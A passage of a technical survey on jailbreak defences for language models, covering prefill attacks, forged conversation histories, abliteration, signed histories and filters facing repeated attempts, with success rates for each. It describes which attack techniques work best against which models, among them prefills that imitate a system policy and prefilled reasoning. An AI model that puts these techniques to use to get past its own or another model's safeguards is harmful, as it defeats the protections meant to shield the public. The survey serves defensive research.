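A company could go further than Anthropic and fix the temperature at 0 for everyone. Most replies would then be repeatable and a regenerate button would rarely produce anything new, which is a serious drawback for ordinary users who want a different version of a poem. Attackers could also still succeed by editing their messages, since best-of-N worked on about 91% of requests to Claude 3 Opus even at temperature 0.

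Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which is meant to allow high temperatures without weakening refusals. The software generates the start of a greedy response and compares it with a list of phrases the model uses to begin refusals. If the opening stops matching, the software discards it and samples a normal reply at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, the software finishes the greedy refusal and returns it.

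At a temperature of 2, this method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts that the model doesn't refuse, it added 2% to 4% to the typical waiting time, and at least 98.1% of those prompts still got ordinary high-temperature sampling. The method avoids most of the drawbacks of fixing the temperature at 0, because responses to creative requests stay varied while a refused request gets nearly the same refusal however often the user regenerates it.

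This defense can't correct a model whose greedy response is already harmful, and every edit to the message produces a new greedy response for the software to check. About half of the messages that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have passed such a check, because they still worked at temperature 0.

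## Prefilled replies and their withdrawal from Claude

Developers using Claude's API could once write the opening of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. Since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the API has rejected such requests. Prefilling is far more useful to an attacker than the temperature setting, which Anthropic removed two months later.

### A reply that has already begun

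With a prefill, an attacker no longer has to wait for a lucky opening. After a request *x* and a prefill of *k* tokens, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_k$, the model's first draw is

$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x,\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_k)$$

A compliant opening therefore makes a refusal much less likely.

Suppose that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with compliant words once in 1,000 attempts, and that after such an opening it goes on to give harmful content 90% of the time. The chance of a harmful reply by this route is

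$$0.001\times 0.9=0.0009$$

so a user who only resamples needs about 1,100 attempts on average. A prefill supplies the opening and leaves only the 90%, so the average falls to 1.1 attempts. The saving grows as refusal training gets better at preventing compliant openings. If the model produced one only once in a million attempts, resampling would take over a million attempts on average, and a prefill would still take 1.1.

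Prefill also works without sampling randomness. In one test, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used greedy decoding to draw one response from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the requests without a prefill and to 65.2% after a short one.

The attacker's weak point is the 90%, because a model can start to comply and then stop. Several of the defences described below train or push it to do so.

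### Why a few words are enough

The usual explanation for why prefill attacks work is that safety training is shallow. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) summarises the version Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the first few tokens of the output determine whether the model refuses, so an attack that gets past those tokens succeeds. Prefill is the most direct way to get past them.

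Kwon tested whether a prefill stops small open-weight models from recognising a request as harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones.

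Kwon points out that part of that result was inevitable. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so text added after the request can't change what the model computed while reading it. The more informative finding is that the model answered despite a strong internal signal of harm. The signal still had some influence with a weaker prefill, under which the model refused 41 of 70 requests. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

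Kwon then added the harm signal back into the model's activations at different points in the reply. The study covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens of the reply.

| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

This supports the shallow account but extends it slightly, because the refusal depends on perhaps a dozen tokens rather than just the first. A stronger intervention copied the model's internal state during a refusal into the early part of the reply and brought the refusal rate back to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals.

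Kwon's most useful addition is a comparison with a base model, which has no safety training. When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefill, harmful content from the base model fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. The prefill steered the base model in the same way even though that model had no trained refusal to override. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, and that any effect specific to safety training is small.

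Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Kwon ran the causal experiments mainly on the smallest Qwen model. Refusals also fell from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter model.

Yang and colleagues tracked the same signals token by token through the prefill. Both weakened as the prefill got longer, but by the end the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harm signal stayed above that level. In both studies, then, the model still contained evidence that the request was harmful, which a defender could use.

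### Fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports the largest test of prefill so far. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, of the safety organisation FAR.AI, tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main benchmark was ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests, largely about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

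For each request, they wrote five versions of every kind of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill to measure what prefill adds to resampling. A response counted only if two automated judges agreed that it gave substantial help.

Resampling alone was enough to get harmful answers from some models. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently, but prefill got harmful answers from them too. On five of the six large recent models that Struppek and colleagues examined most closely, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests, and all 23 kinds together came close to 100%. On the sixth, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, all 23 together reached 75%.

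Larger models were no safer in general. In one Qwen3 family of reasoning models, the bigger ones were easier to break.

Success rates varied widely by type of prefill. The most effective type, which imitated an internal system message or policy, succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests across the six models. Invented scholarly references on the topic reached 67.5%, and text suggesting that a set of instructions was already under way reached 67.3%. A general expression of willingness reached 19.6%, while one that named the request reached 47.1%. Scrambled or heavily broken-up text did badly. A defence that blocks a polite, generic opening may therefore still fail against stronger prefills.

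Each judge had 115 chances per request to wrongly flag a response as harmful, so false alarms could inflate these rates. The plain attempts gave the judges just as many chances, so errors that are equally likely on all responses can't explain the gap, though errors that are more likely on half-compliant text than on clean refusals could explain some of it. Struppek and colleagues read some responses by hand and found a few judging mistakes in both directions, which they don't think affect the overall trends. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most of their requests needed general knowledge rather than specialist reasoning.

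### Models that reason first

With a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the visible answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking then tended to write the harmful content inside the reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code. Someone running the model locally can read the reasoning, but a hosted service that hides it would show only the refusal.

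GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, resisted this better. Prefilling the reasoning of the 120-billion-parameter version succeeded on 25% of requests, even with all 23 kinds of prefill available. Leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the final answer instead raised the success rate to at least 99%.

Skipping the reasoning made the model worse at hard problems. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. A prefill written specifically for GPT-OSS imitated the short safety assessment that the model usually writes, but with a permissive verdict. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer answers, and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points.

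The same approach raised the attack success rate on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next to 54.8%, from about 32% with the best general-purpose prefill. Cutting the reasoning short after the prefill raised it to 83.8%. Training these models to reason about safety clearly made generic prefills less effective, but an attacker who can prefill the start of the reasoning can also write its conclusion.

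### Training the refusal back in

A model can learn to refuse even when an attacker has written the start of its reply. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) taught models to respond to an attacked prompt as they would to a clean one. In the version that worked, they recorded the model's normal response to a harmful request and fine-tuned the model to give that same response after a prefill.

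Before training, the share of requests that Gemma 3 27B answered was 52 percentage points higher with a prefill than without one. After training, the difference averaged zero across that model and Llama 3.1 8B.

Three other versions trained the model to keep its internal activations the same instead of its output, and all three failed. Kwon's point about reading order explains why. These methods compare activations over the text that the clean and attacked prompts share, which here is the request. A prefill comes after the request and can't change the activations there, so the training has nothing to correct.

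The zero is impressive, but it is a difference between two rates, so a model that answered every harmful request without a prefill would also get zero. Gautam and colleagues' results show how this could mislead. When they trained Gemma to stay calm under repeated rejection, its prefill measure improved from 52 to 40 points while its failure rate on jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The test also used the same 23 types of prefill as the training, so the result is only weak evidence about new types. Scores on samples of two general benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

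*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers prefill as part of a defence aimed mainly at abliteration, an attack that edits a model's parameters to remove its ability to refuse. Abliteration finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then deletes it. INSEP trains the model before release so that the two kinds of request overlap along that direction. A separate part of the training addresses prefill by rewarding refusals that follow a compliant opening.

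On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score under prefill from 0.101 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and general knowledge scores stayed the same. Two other defences against abliteration, ART and ReFAT, made the model more vulnerable to prefill than it was without protection, raising the harm score to 0.302 and 0.528 respectively.

The prefill in this test was an affirmative opening, the kind of text used in INSEP's training. The unprotected model's score was already low, which fits the weak results Struppek and colleagues got from prefills expressing generic willingness. The 0.022 doesn't show how INSEP would perform against their stronger prefill types.

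### Restoring the refusal while the model runs

J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, adjusts the model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. Just before the reply begins, J-Anchor records how strongly the model represents the request as harmful and how strongly it leans towards refusing. If both signals are low, J-Anchor does nothing. Otherwise, it monitors the refusal signal through the prefill and the rest of the reply, and strengthens it whenever it falls too far.

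The table gives attack success on the 313 requests, with a short prefill and with one of 500 tokens.

| Model | Short prefill | Short, with J-Anchor | 500 tokens | 500 tokens, with J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

The method only slightly increased wrongful refusals. On XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, the refusal rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma. On a second set of harmless questions, Qwen3.5's rate rose from 11.7% to 17%. The strongest rival methods stopped about as many attacks but often caused far more wrongful refusals. With one of them, Gemma refused 60% of the harmless XSTest questions.

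The initial check on the request keeps the protection from interfering with ordinary use. Without it, Qwen3.5's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87% to 43%, because the software pushed the model towards refusal while it did mathematics. The check is probably also the easiest part to attack. A request disguised well enough that the model didn't register it as risky would switch off the protection before the prefill began.

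On Gemma, pushing the activations in random directions stopped the attacks almost as well as J-Anchor did, so J-Anchor's success there may have little to do with restoring refusal specifically. On the other three models, 35% to 50% of short prefills still succeeded after random pushes, so the results on those models are much better evidence for the method.

Yang and colleagues also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning and generated one greedy response per request. So the results don't cover prefilled reasoning, and a user who could resample would have more chances than the one per request counted in the table.

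### What Anthropic changed

*Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's launch notes, lists the removal of prefill as a breaking change. A request that ends with a partly written Claude reply now returns an error. According to Anthropic's migration guide, such requests also return an error on Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5, and on Sonnet 5.

Neither document gives a reason for the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mentions it when describing an automated audit, in which one model tests another for bad behaviour. Anthropic let the auditing model keep prefill because it helps a little in getting Claude to describe itself. But it told the scoring model that misbehaviour after a prefill "does not reflect an opportunity for real-world misuse", since the public no longer had the feature. Many of the audit's misuse scores therefore exclude how Opus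 4.6 behaves when someone else starts its reply.

Anthropic recognised that removing prefill closes off a kind of misuse, but this does not show that it removed prefill for that reason. A security motive is plausible. Gautam and colleagues describe earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that jailbroke leading models, including Claude, on nearly every request and found prefill especially effective on models served through an API. A product motive is also plausible, because a prefilled answer fits badly with a model that is meant to reason before it writes. Opus 4.6 introduced a mode in which Claude decides how much to reason before answering, and at the default setting it almost always reasons first.

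The audit still covered a weaker technique, in which the auditor inserts complete earlier replies in Claude's voice. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 resisted this slightly better than Opus 4.5.

### What developers lost

Anthropic now recommends that developers who used prefill to control format switch to structured outputs, which make replies follow a format the developer defines, or to instructions in the system prompt.

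The developer ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that there had been "no deprecation period", which made the change hard for anyone with prefills scattered through a large program. Anthropic's launch notes for the same release say that an older way of requesting structured outputs would keep working for the time being, while prefill stopped working immediately on the new model. Developers could still use prefill on earlier Claude models.

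ProAndMax wrote a small program that intercepts each prefill and turns it into a system prompt instruction to begin the reply with exactly that text. ProAndMax says the output is the same, which may be true for data records. But prefill is an effective attack because it forces the start of the reply, and with this program Claude has to generate the opening itself and can refuse to if the request is harmful.

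The new rule also affected developers who weren't trying to steer a reply. Software agents often keep a running history, which sometimes ends with a message from the assistant. Agno, which makes an agent toolkit, reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that such conversations had caused silent failures or malformed requests. Its fix, released in April, adds a user message to the end of the conversation.

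In June, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity hit the same error and complained in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70% of requests failed. The user didn't know whether Anthropic or Antigravity had changed something. Anthropic's rule was four months old by then, so Antigravity is more likely to have made the change.

It is unclear which other companies still offer prefill on hosted models. Struppek and colleagues say that several providers' APIs support it, but they don't name the providers.

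For Anthropic's newer models, withdrawing prefills probably improves security more than the later removal of temperature. An attacker who used to need one or two attempts must again search for a compliant opening by resampling or changing the request. In the example at the start of this section, that raises the average from 1.1 attempts to about 1,100. Earlier Claude models that still accept prefills lack this protection.

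A company could also keep prefill and defend against it. Kwon notes that a filter that reads only the user's request is immune to this attack, because the request is the same with or without a prefill. Such a filter can still miss harmful requests with unfamiliar wording. Kwon's own probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests worded differently.

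### Why withdrawal can't protect open-weight models

Anthropic can reject prefills because requests to Claude pass through its servers, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot screen requests this way. J-Anchor has the same limitation. It would suit a company that hosts an open-weight model for others, but someone running the model locally can leave it out.

Consistency training and INSEP change the model's parameters, so they still work against a local user who runs the model as released. A user willing to modify the model has other options, such as abliteration. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of three of the models they studied, without any prefill. With five attempts per request, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, the ordinary version to 92% and GPT-OSS 120B to 98%. These rates were roughly the same as those for all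 23 kinds of prefill combined.

INSEP makes that modification harder too. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the harm score from 0.847 to 0.171 under the strongest of four abliteration attacks. Brugere and colleagues did not test whether this protection survives further training on harmful examples.

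## Editing earlier turns and tying a conversation to its history

A prefill supplies the opening of the reply that a model is about to write. Changing earlier turns also affects that reply, because a chat model works from the whole conversation each time it answers:

$$a_n\sim P(\,\cdot\mid s,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{n-1},a_{n-1},u_n)$$

Here *s* is the developer's system prompt, each *u* is a message from the user and each *a* is a reply from the model.

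When a user edits message $u_k$ in a chat app and resends it, the app discards the reply $a_k$, which may be a refusal, and everything after it. A developer whose program sends the conversation history to the model can also rewrite the model's replies, so that the model appears to have agreed to something it refused.

### How much a refusal in the history matters

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* that refusals and safety warnings left in a conversation make a model more likely to refuse later requests.

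*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind J-Anchor) measured the effect on eight recent models. The researchers took 50 real questions from a computer security forum. In each, the technique could serve defence or attack, or it was unclear whether the person had permission to use it. They sent every question on its own, after two invented refusals of the same question, and after two invented acceptances. The table gives the share of questions that each model fully answered.

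| Model | Question alone | After invented refusals | After invented acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| All eight | 75% | 58% | 81% |

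Invented refusals made the comparison cleaner, because with real refusals, the questions that had a refusal in their history would also have been the ones the models were most inclined to refuse.

The refusals lowered the rate for every model, by 17.5 percentage points overall, so a user who edits a refusal away could expect to regain about that much on similar questions. The gain might be smaller in practice, because a user normally has one refusal to remove, not two identical ones. Invented refusals had little effect on harmless questions, and models still fully answered 397 of 400.

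Invented acceptances added less than 6 points to the rate for the question alone. In a smaller repeat, with 20 questions, five models and three responses each, they added nothing, while the refusals again lowered the rate by about 19 points. But the models already answered 75% of the questions in the main test and 93% in the repeat, so the rate had little room to rise. These results therefore don't show how an invented acceptance would affect a request that a model nearly always refuses.

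An invented acceptance of a different request also made models more likely to answer. In a control with 20 questions, models fully answered 42% after invented refusals, 68% after an invented exchange in which the assistant helped with a password reset, and 77% after invented acceptances of the question itself. Much of the effect seems to come from whether the assistant has been helpful so far. In the main test, only Sonnet 4.6 answered fewer questions after acceptances than after refusals.

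GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, classified the responses. Three security experts on the research team reviewed 200 of its labels, focusing on borderline cases, and confirmed all of them.

Earlier turns can also make a model less likely to answer an attacker in full. Yang and colleagues put 75 questions into conversations that moved from explanation to feasibility to a limited demonstration, and then asked for another version. The share of full answers fell from 74% for the question alone to 57%. Of the responses that changed from full answers to refusals, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed full answers. Some models may use earlier turns to detect where a conversation is heading, so deleting those turns would remove useful evidence. But recognising bad intent can't be the whole explanation, because full answers to harmless questions also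 fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200.

### Why an API trusts the history it receives

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so each request has to include the earlier turns. With many APIs, the client (the developer's own program) supplies them. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) explains that providers chose this design for scalability. A server that doesn't store conversations can answer any request without first looking up the earlier turns.

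The server joins the messages into one text and labels each one by speaker. An invented reply labeled as the assistant's has the same form as a real one, and the model has no separate record to check it against.

Russinovich and Salem (2025) named the resulting weakness the Context Compliance Attack in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's post. The attacker adds an invented assistant turn in which the model appears to offer help, then accepts the offer. The attack needs no search for special wording. Russinovich and Salem allowed up to five attempts per task and checked the outputs by hand.

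Microsoft's post reports results for 20 models on ten tasks. Eighteen of the models, including GPT-4.5, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the restricted content on at least six tasks, and eight did so on all ten. The other two, both Llama 2 models, did not produce it on any task.

The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 accepted invented histories, but its figures don't show how much those histories increased the risk. Russinovich and Salem didn't report how often the same models complied with a plain request, and some of the tasks were mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation. Ordinary resampling would also have produced some successes over five attempts.

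In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined invented conversation histories with other techniques, including rewriting the request between attempts. The attack succeeded within ten attempts on 89% of AdvBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 82% of those to GPT-4o. On average across five defences, two versions of the attack got through 93% and 82% of the time. These rates are for the combined techniques, so they can't be attributed to the invented histories alone.

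Meng and colleagues also argue that an attacker doesn't always need an API. If a website passes typed text to the model without cleaning it, a user's message can imitate the markers between turns, and the model may then read part of that message as an earlier exchange. Databases have a similar problem, where text typed into a form can run as a command. A chat server can prevent the attack by treating any markers in a user's message as ordinary text.

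Switching to secret markers would be a harder defence to adopt, because a model learns its markers during training. When Meng and colleagues retrained the small model Gemma 2 2B to use a different set, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

### Whether models notice an invented reply

If models could reliably recognise words they hadn't written, the server would have less need to check the history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on 14 models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They replaced some assistant turns in ordinary multi-turn conversations with text from another source, then asked each model how likely it was that a given turn had been tampered with.

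Claude Opus 4.6 did best. About 80% of the time, it gave a replaced turn a higher probability of having been replaced than an original one, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers asked models only to continue a tampered conversation, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so without prompting.

A model can resist an inserted reply without recognising that it was inserted. In another test, the researchers inserted a reply that committed the model to the opposite of its usual preference on a trivial choice, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and then asked for a final answer. In 28% of cases, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked afterwards, still accepted the inserted reply as its own.

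The cues models use to detect inserted text are also easy to change. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags. Inserted text that imitated a model's own style was harder to detect. Wang and colleagues mostly used innocuous material, so their rates don't measure how often a model would reject an invented agreement to do harm. Still, the results suggest that a provider shouldn't rely on a model to authenticate its own history.

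### What the check on Claude Opus 5.5 covers

The check on altered histories in Claude Opus 5.5's API covers only part of the problem. The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer's program sends back with the next request so that Claude can build on it. AWS's guide *Thinking encryption* tells developers who use Claude through Amazon to return each block complete and unmodified. On Opus 5.5, the system prompt, the available tools and every message before the block must also stay the same.

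A mismatch causes an error by default for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Developers with older accounts get the error only if they ask for it. A developer can instead tell the API to drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account.

Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* gives the reason as hindering distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because someone who altered the earlier turns could make Claude write out its hidden reasoning in plain text. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The article doesn't mention jailbreaks of Claude itself, but it warns that a distilled copy could have dangerous capabilities without Claude's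 safeguards.

The check doesn't stop a user from removing a refusal. Suppose a conversation has two completed exchanges, each with its own thinking block, and Claude refused in the second. If a program changes the second user message but sends everything else back unchanged, the second thinking block no longer matches and the API rejects the request. But when a user edits that message in the chat app, the app discards both the refusal and its thinking block. Only the first block remains, and nothing before it has changed, so the request passes.

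The check also doesn't show that Claude wrote the visible replies. According to Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, developers can remove secrets or personal data from a history if they also remove every thinking block after that point. The guide also allows another company's model to take a turn in the conversation. The API must therefore accept some assistant text that Claude never wrote, and an attacker willing to lose Claude's earlier reasoning could still send an invented reply. There appears to be no public test of how Opus 5.5 responds to such a reply.

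The check interferes with some ordinary software. OpenRouter's description of the same mechanism on Claude Fable 5.1 lists edits that can trigger it, such as inserting a reminder and later deleting it, summarising old turns in place, or changing the system prompt. Anthropic has added ways to do these things without editing the conversation history, including system messages that developers can place mid-conversation.

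Developers already had a financial reason to leave old turns alone. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* explains that the API can reuse earlier processing only if the start of a request exactly matches the start of a recent one. On Opus 5.5, reading 100,000 tokens from this cache costs 2 cents, while processing them afresh costs 40 cents. The difference matters to a company with millions of conversations, but it would hardly deter someone trying to jailbreak the model.

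### Server-held, signed and append-only histories

One of the two defences Russinovich and Salem recommend against invented replies is to keep the conversation on the server, so that the client sends only the new message. Microsoft says that ChatGPT and its own Copilot work this way and aren't susceptible to the attack. The protection depends on the server also removing imitation markers from typed messages. Storing every conversation can be expensive, and some customers would prefer that the provider didn't keep that data.

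The other defence leaves the history with the client but has the server sign it. After each reply, the server uses a secret key *K* to compute a code from the whole conversation so far:

$$\sigma_k=\mathrm{MAC}_K(s,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_k,a_k)$$

The client returns the message authentication code (MAC) with the history, and the server recomputes it. If anyone has changed a word, the two codes won't match, and the client can't produce a valid new one without *K*. The code has to cover the whole conversation, because if the server signed each reply separately, an attacker could move a genuine "yes" from a harmless question to a harmful one.

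A valid signature shows that a history is genuine, but not that it is complete. If the model refuses at the fifth turn, the signed history up to the fourth is still valid, as edit and regenerate buttons require, so the user can continue from there as though the refusal had never happened.

In an append-only conversation, people add turns at the end and never change old ones. Anthropic recommends this to developers, and a provider could enforce it by keeping the history on its server and refusing to return to an earlier turn. The table compares these designs with the check on Opus 5.5.

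| Design | Can a client invent a reply? | Can a user remove a refusal? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-held, unchecked | Yes | Yes | No protection |
| Opus 5.5 check | Yes, but later reasoning is lost | Yes | Disrupts some software |
| Signed history | No | Yes, by returning to an earlier point | Blocks harmless edits by developers |
| Server-held, with editing | No | Yes, with the edit button | Storage |
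| Server-held, append-only | No | Only by starting a new chat | Mistakes stay in the context |

No design in the table prevents a user from opening a new chat, where the context contains no refusals. An append-only rule just makes retrying less convenient, since an attacker who had spent many turns building up a conversation would have to rebuild it. Protecting the history is therefore a much better defence against invented replies than against repeated attempts.

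For open-weight models, Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. That would be difficult to build, and a user with the parameters could try to remove the requirement through further training.

### What honest users gain from editing

Strict rules about history also have a drawback for ordinary users, because a conversation that can only be added to keeps all its mistakes. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, use the term "context pollution" for outdated or contradictory text that continues to influence the model after the user has changed course. They built a chat program in which a user can describe a correction in plain language and a model rewrites the whole conversation to match. For example, someone who asked about the wrong country's economy can correct the question and have the later answers updated as well.

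Seventeen people tried three such tasks with this program and with a standard chat. They rated the editable version higher for clarity, confidence and ease of use, and said they would be less likely to abandon the conversation and start again. Fifteen of the 17 said they would use the feature in a real product. In three sample conversations, one for each task, 71% of the tokens in the standard version were in turns that a later correction had replaced.

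This is early evidence. Nearly all the participants worked in research or software, every task involved the kind of correction the program was designed for, and the participants knew which version they were using. The statistical tests counted each person's three tasks as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 17 people justifies. Some participants disliked losing the original text.

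Existing edit buttons meet only part of this need. Before the tasks, 16 of the 17 participants said they usually correct a chatbot by sending another message, and six said they edit the original message. ChatGPT and Claude start a new branch when a user edits an early message, so the user has to ask the later questions again.

The program Barry and Hines built changes the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. In a public product, it would let ordinary users make the model appear to have said something it didn't, which is what the Context Compliance Attack requires. Barry and Hines acknowledge that editable histories raise security and accountability problems, but leave them to later work.

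A provider could offer much of the benefit more safely by making the changes on its own server. The user would correct a question, the model would answer the later questions again, and the server would sign the new history. The model would then have written every reply in that history. This would take more computing than rewriting the text, but the model could refuse at any point.

Anthropic's API already offers a limited kind of server-made edit. On request, it summarises a long conversation and returns the summary in a signed block, which the developer sends in place of the old messages. If the server also signed rewrites that followed the user's instructions, it would have to check each one first, because a user could ask for a version in which the assistant had agreed to help with an attack.

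## Safety filters that face the same request many times

Protecting a conversation's history doesn't stop a user from asking again in a new chat. A provider can also check every attempt with a filter, but how well that works against a persistent user depends on whether the filter's mistakes change from one attempt to the next.

An input filter checks the request before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. In a self-check, the model evaluates the request as part of writing its answer.

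| Check | If the user regenerates | If the user edits the message |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input filter | Same text, same verdict | New text, possibly a new verdict |
| Output filter | New response, possibly a new verdict | New response, possibly a new verdict |
| Self-check | The model judges again and may change its mind | The model judges a new text |

Suppose an attack gets a harmful response from the unprotected model on half of all attempts (*p* = 0.5), and a filter misses 5% of what it should block (*m* = 0.05). On the first attempt, 2.5% of requests succeed with either an input or an output filter. After *N* attempts with unchanged wording, the shares are

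$$\text{fixed input filter: } m\,[1-(1-p)^N]\qquad\quad \text{output filter: } 1-(1-pm)^N$$

After 100 attempts, the input filter has failed on 5% of the requests and the output filter on 92%. The second formula assumes that the output filter's misses are independent. Responses to the same request tend to be similar, so a real output filter will usually do better than the formula suggests. The second formula also applies to a self-check, with *m* as the chance that the model wrongly clears the request.

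Anthropic runs classifiers on both requests and responses. Its *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that sending a blocked request to the same model again "usually results in another refusal".

### A self-check that stopped 99.8% of attempts

SAGE, a self-check that Ding and colleagues published in 2025, adds instructions for the model to analyse each request for harm before answering or refusing, all in a single response. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate classifier that reads only the request.

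Gemma 2 9B received one fixed attack prompt for each of 100 HarmBench requests, and each prompt was sent 100 times. The rates per attempt are therefore based on 10,000 attempts, while the number of broken requests is out of 100.

| Result on Gemma 2 9B | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with no harmful response | 99.77% | 95.56% |
| Harmful responses | about 23 | about 444 |
| Requests broken at least once | 12 | 10 |
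| Harmful responses per broken request | about 2 | about 44 |

LlamaGuard-3 let through nearly 20 times as many harmful responses as SAGE, but almost all were repeats. It consistently missed a few attack prompts, and when a prompt got through, Gemma gave a harmful response about 60% of the time. SAGE's failures were rare and spread over more requests. The rate per attempt counts every harmful response, but a persistent user needs only one per request.

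SAGE still protects much better against a user who soon gives up. If the harmful responses were spread evenly among the broken requests, ten attempts at each request would break about two under SAGE and nearly all of the ten vulnerable ones under LlamaGuard-3. SAGE's advantage disappears between ten and 100 attempts, and more requests would probably break under it after that.

The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, since SAGE failed on 15, 8 and 12 requests in three similar runs on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues graded the harmful responses from the run with 15 failures and found usable detail in the responses to only one request. The results are good evidence that a rate per attempt can mislead, but weak evidence that SAGE would let a persistent user do serious harm on Gemma.

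The 95.56% also overstates what LlamaGuard-3 did by itself. It blocked 92.5% of attempts, and in about another 3%, Gemma received the prompt but didn't give a harmful answer. SAGE has no separate blocking step, so all of its refusals come from Gemma.

### Separating the safety judgement from the answer

To see how much SAGE's failures depended on chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the model's temperature at 0. They also tested SelfDefend, which has a separate model check the request, always at temperature 0. The table shows how many requests got past each defense within 100 attempts per request, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

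| Model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
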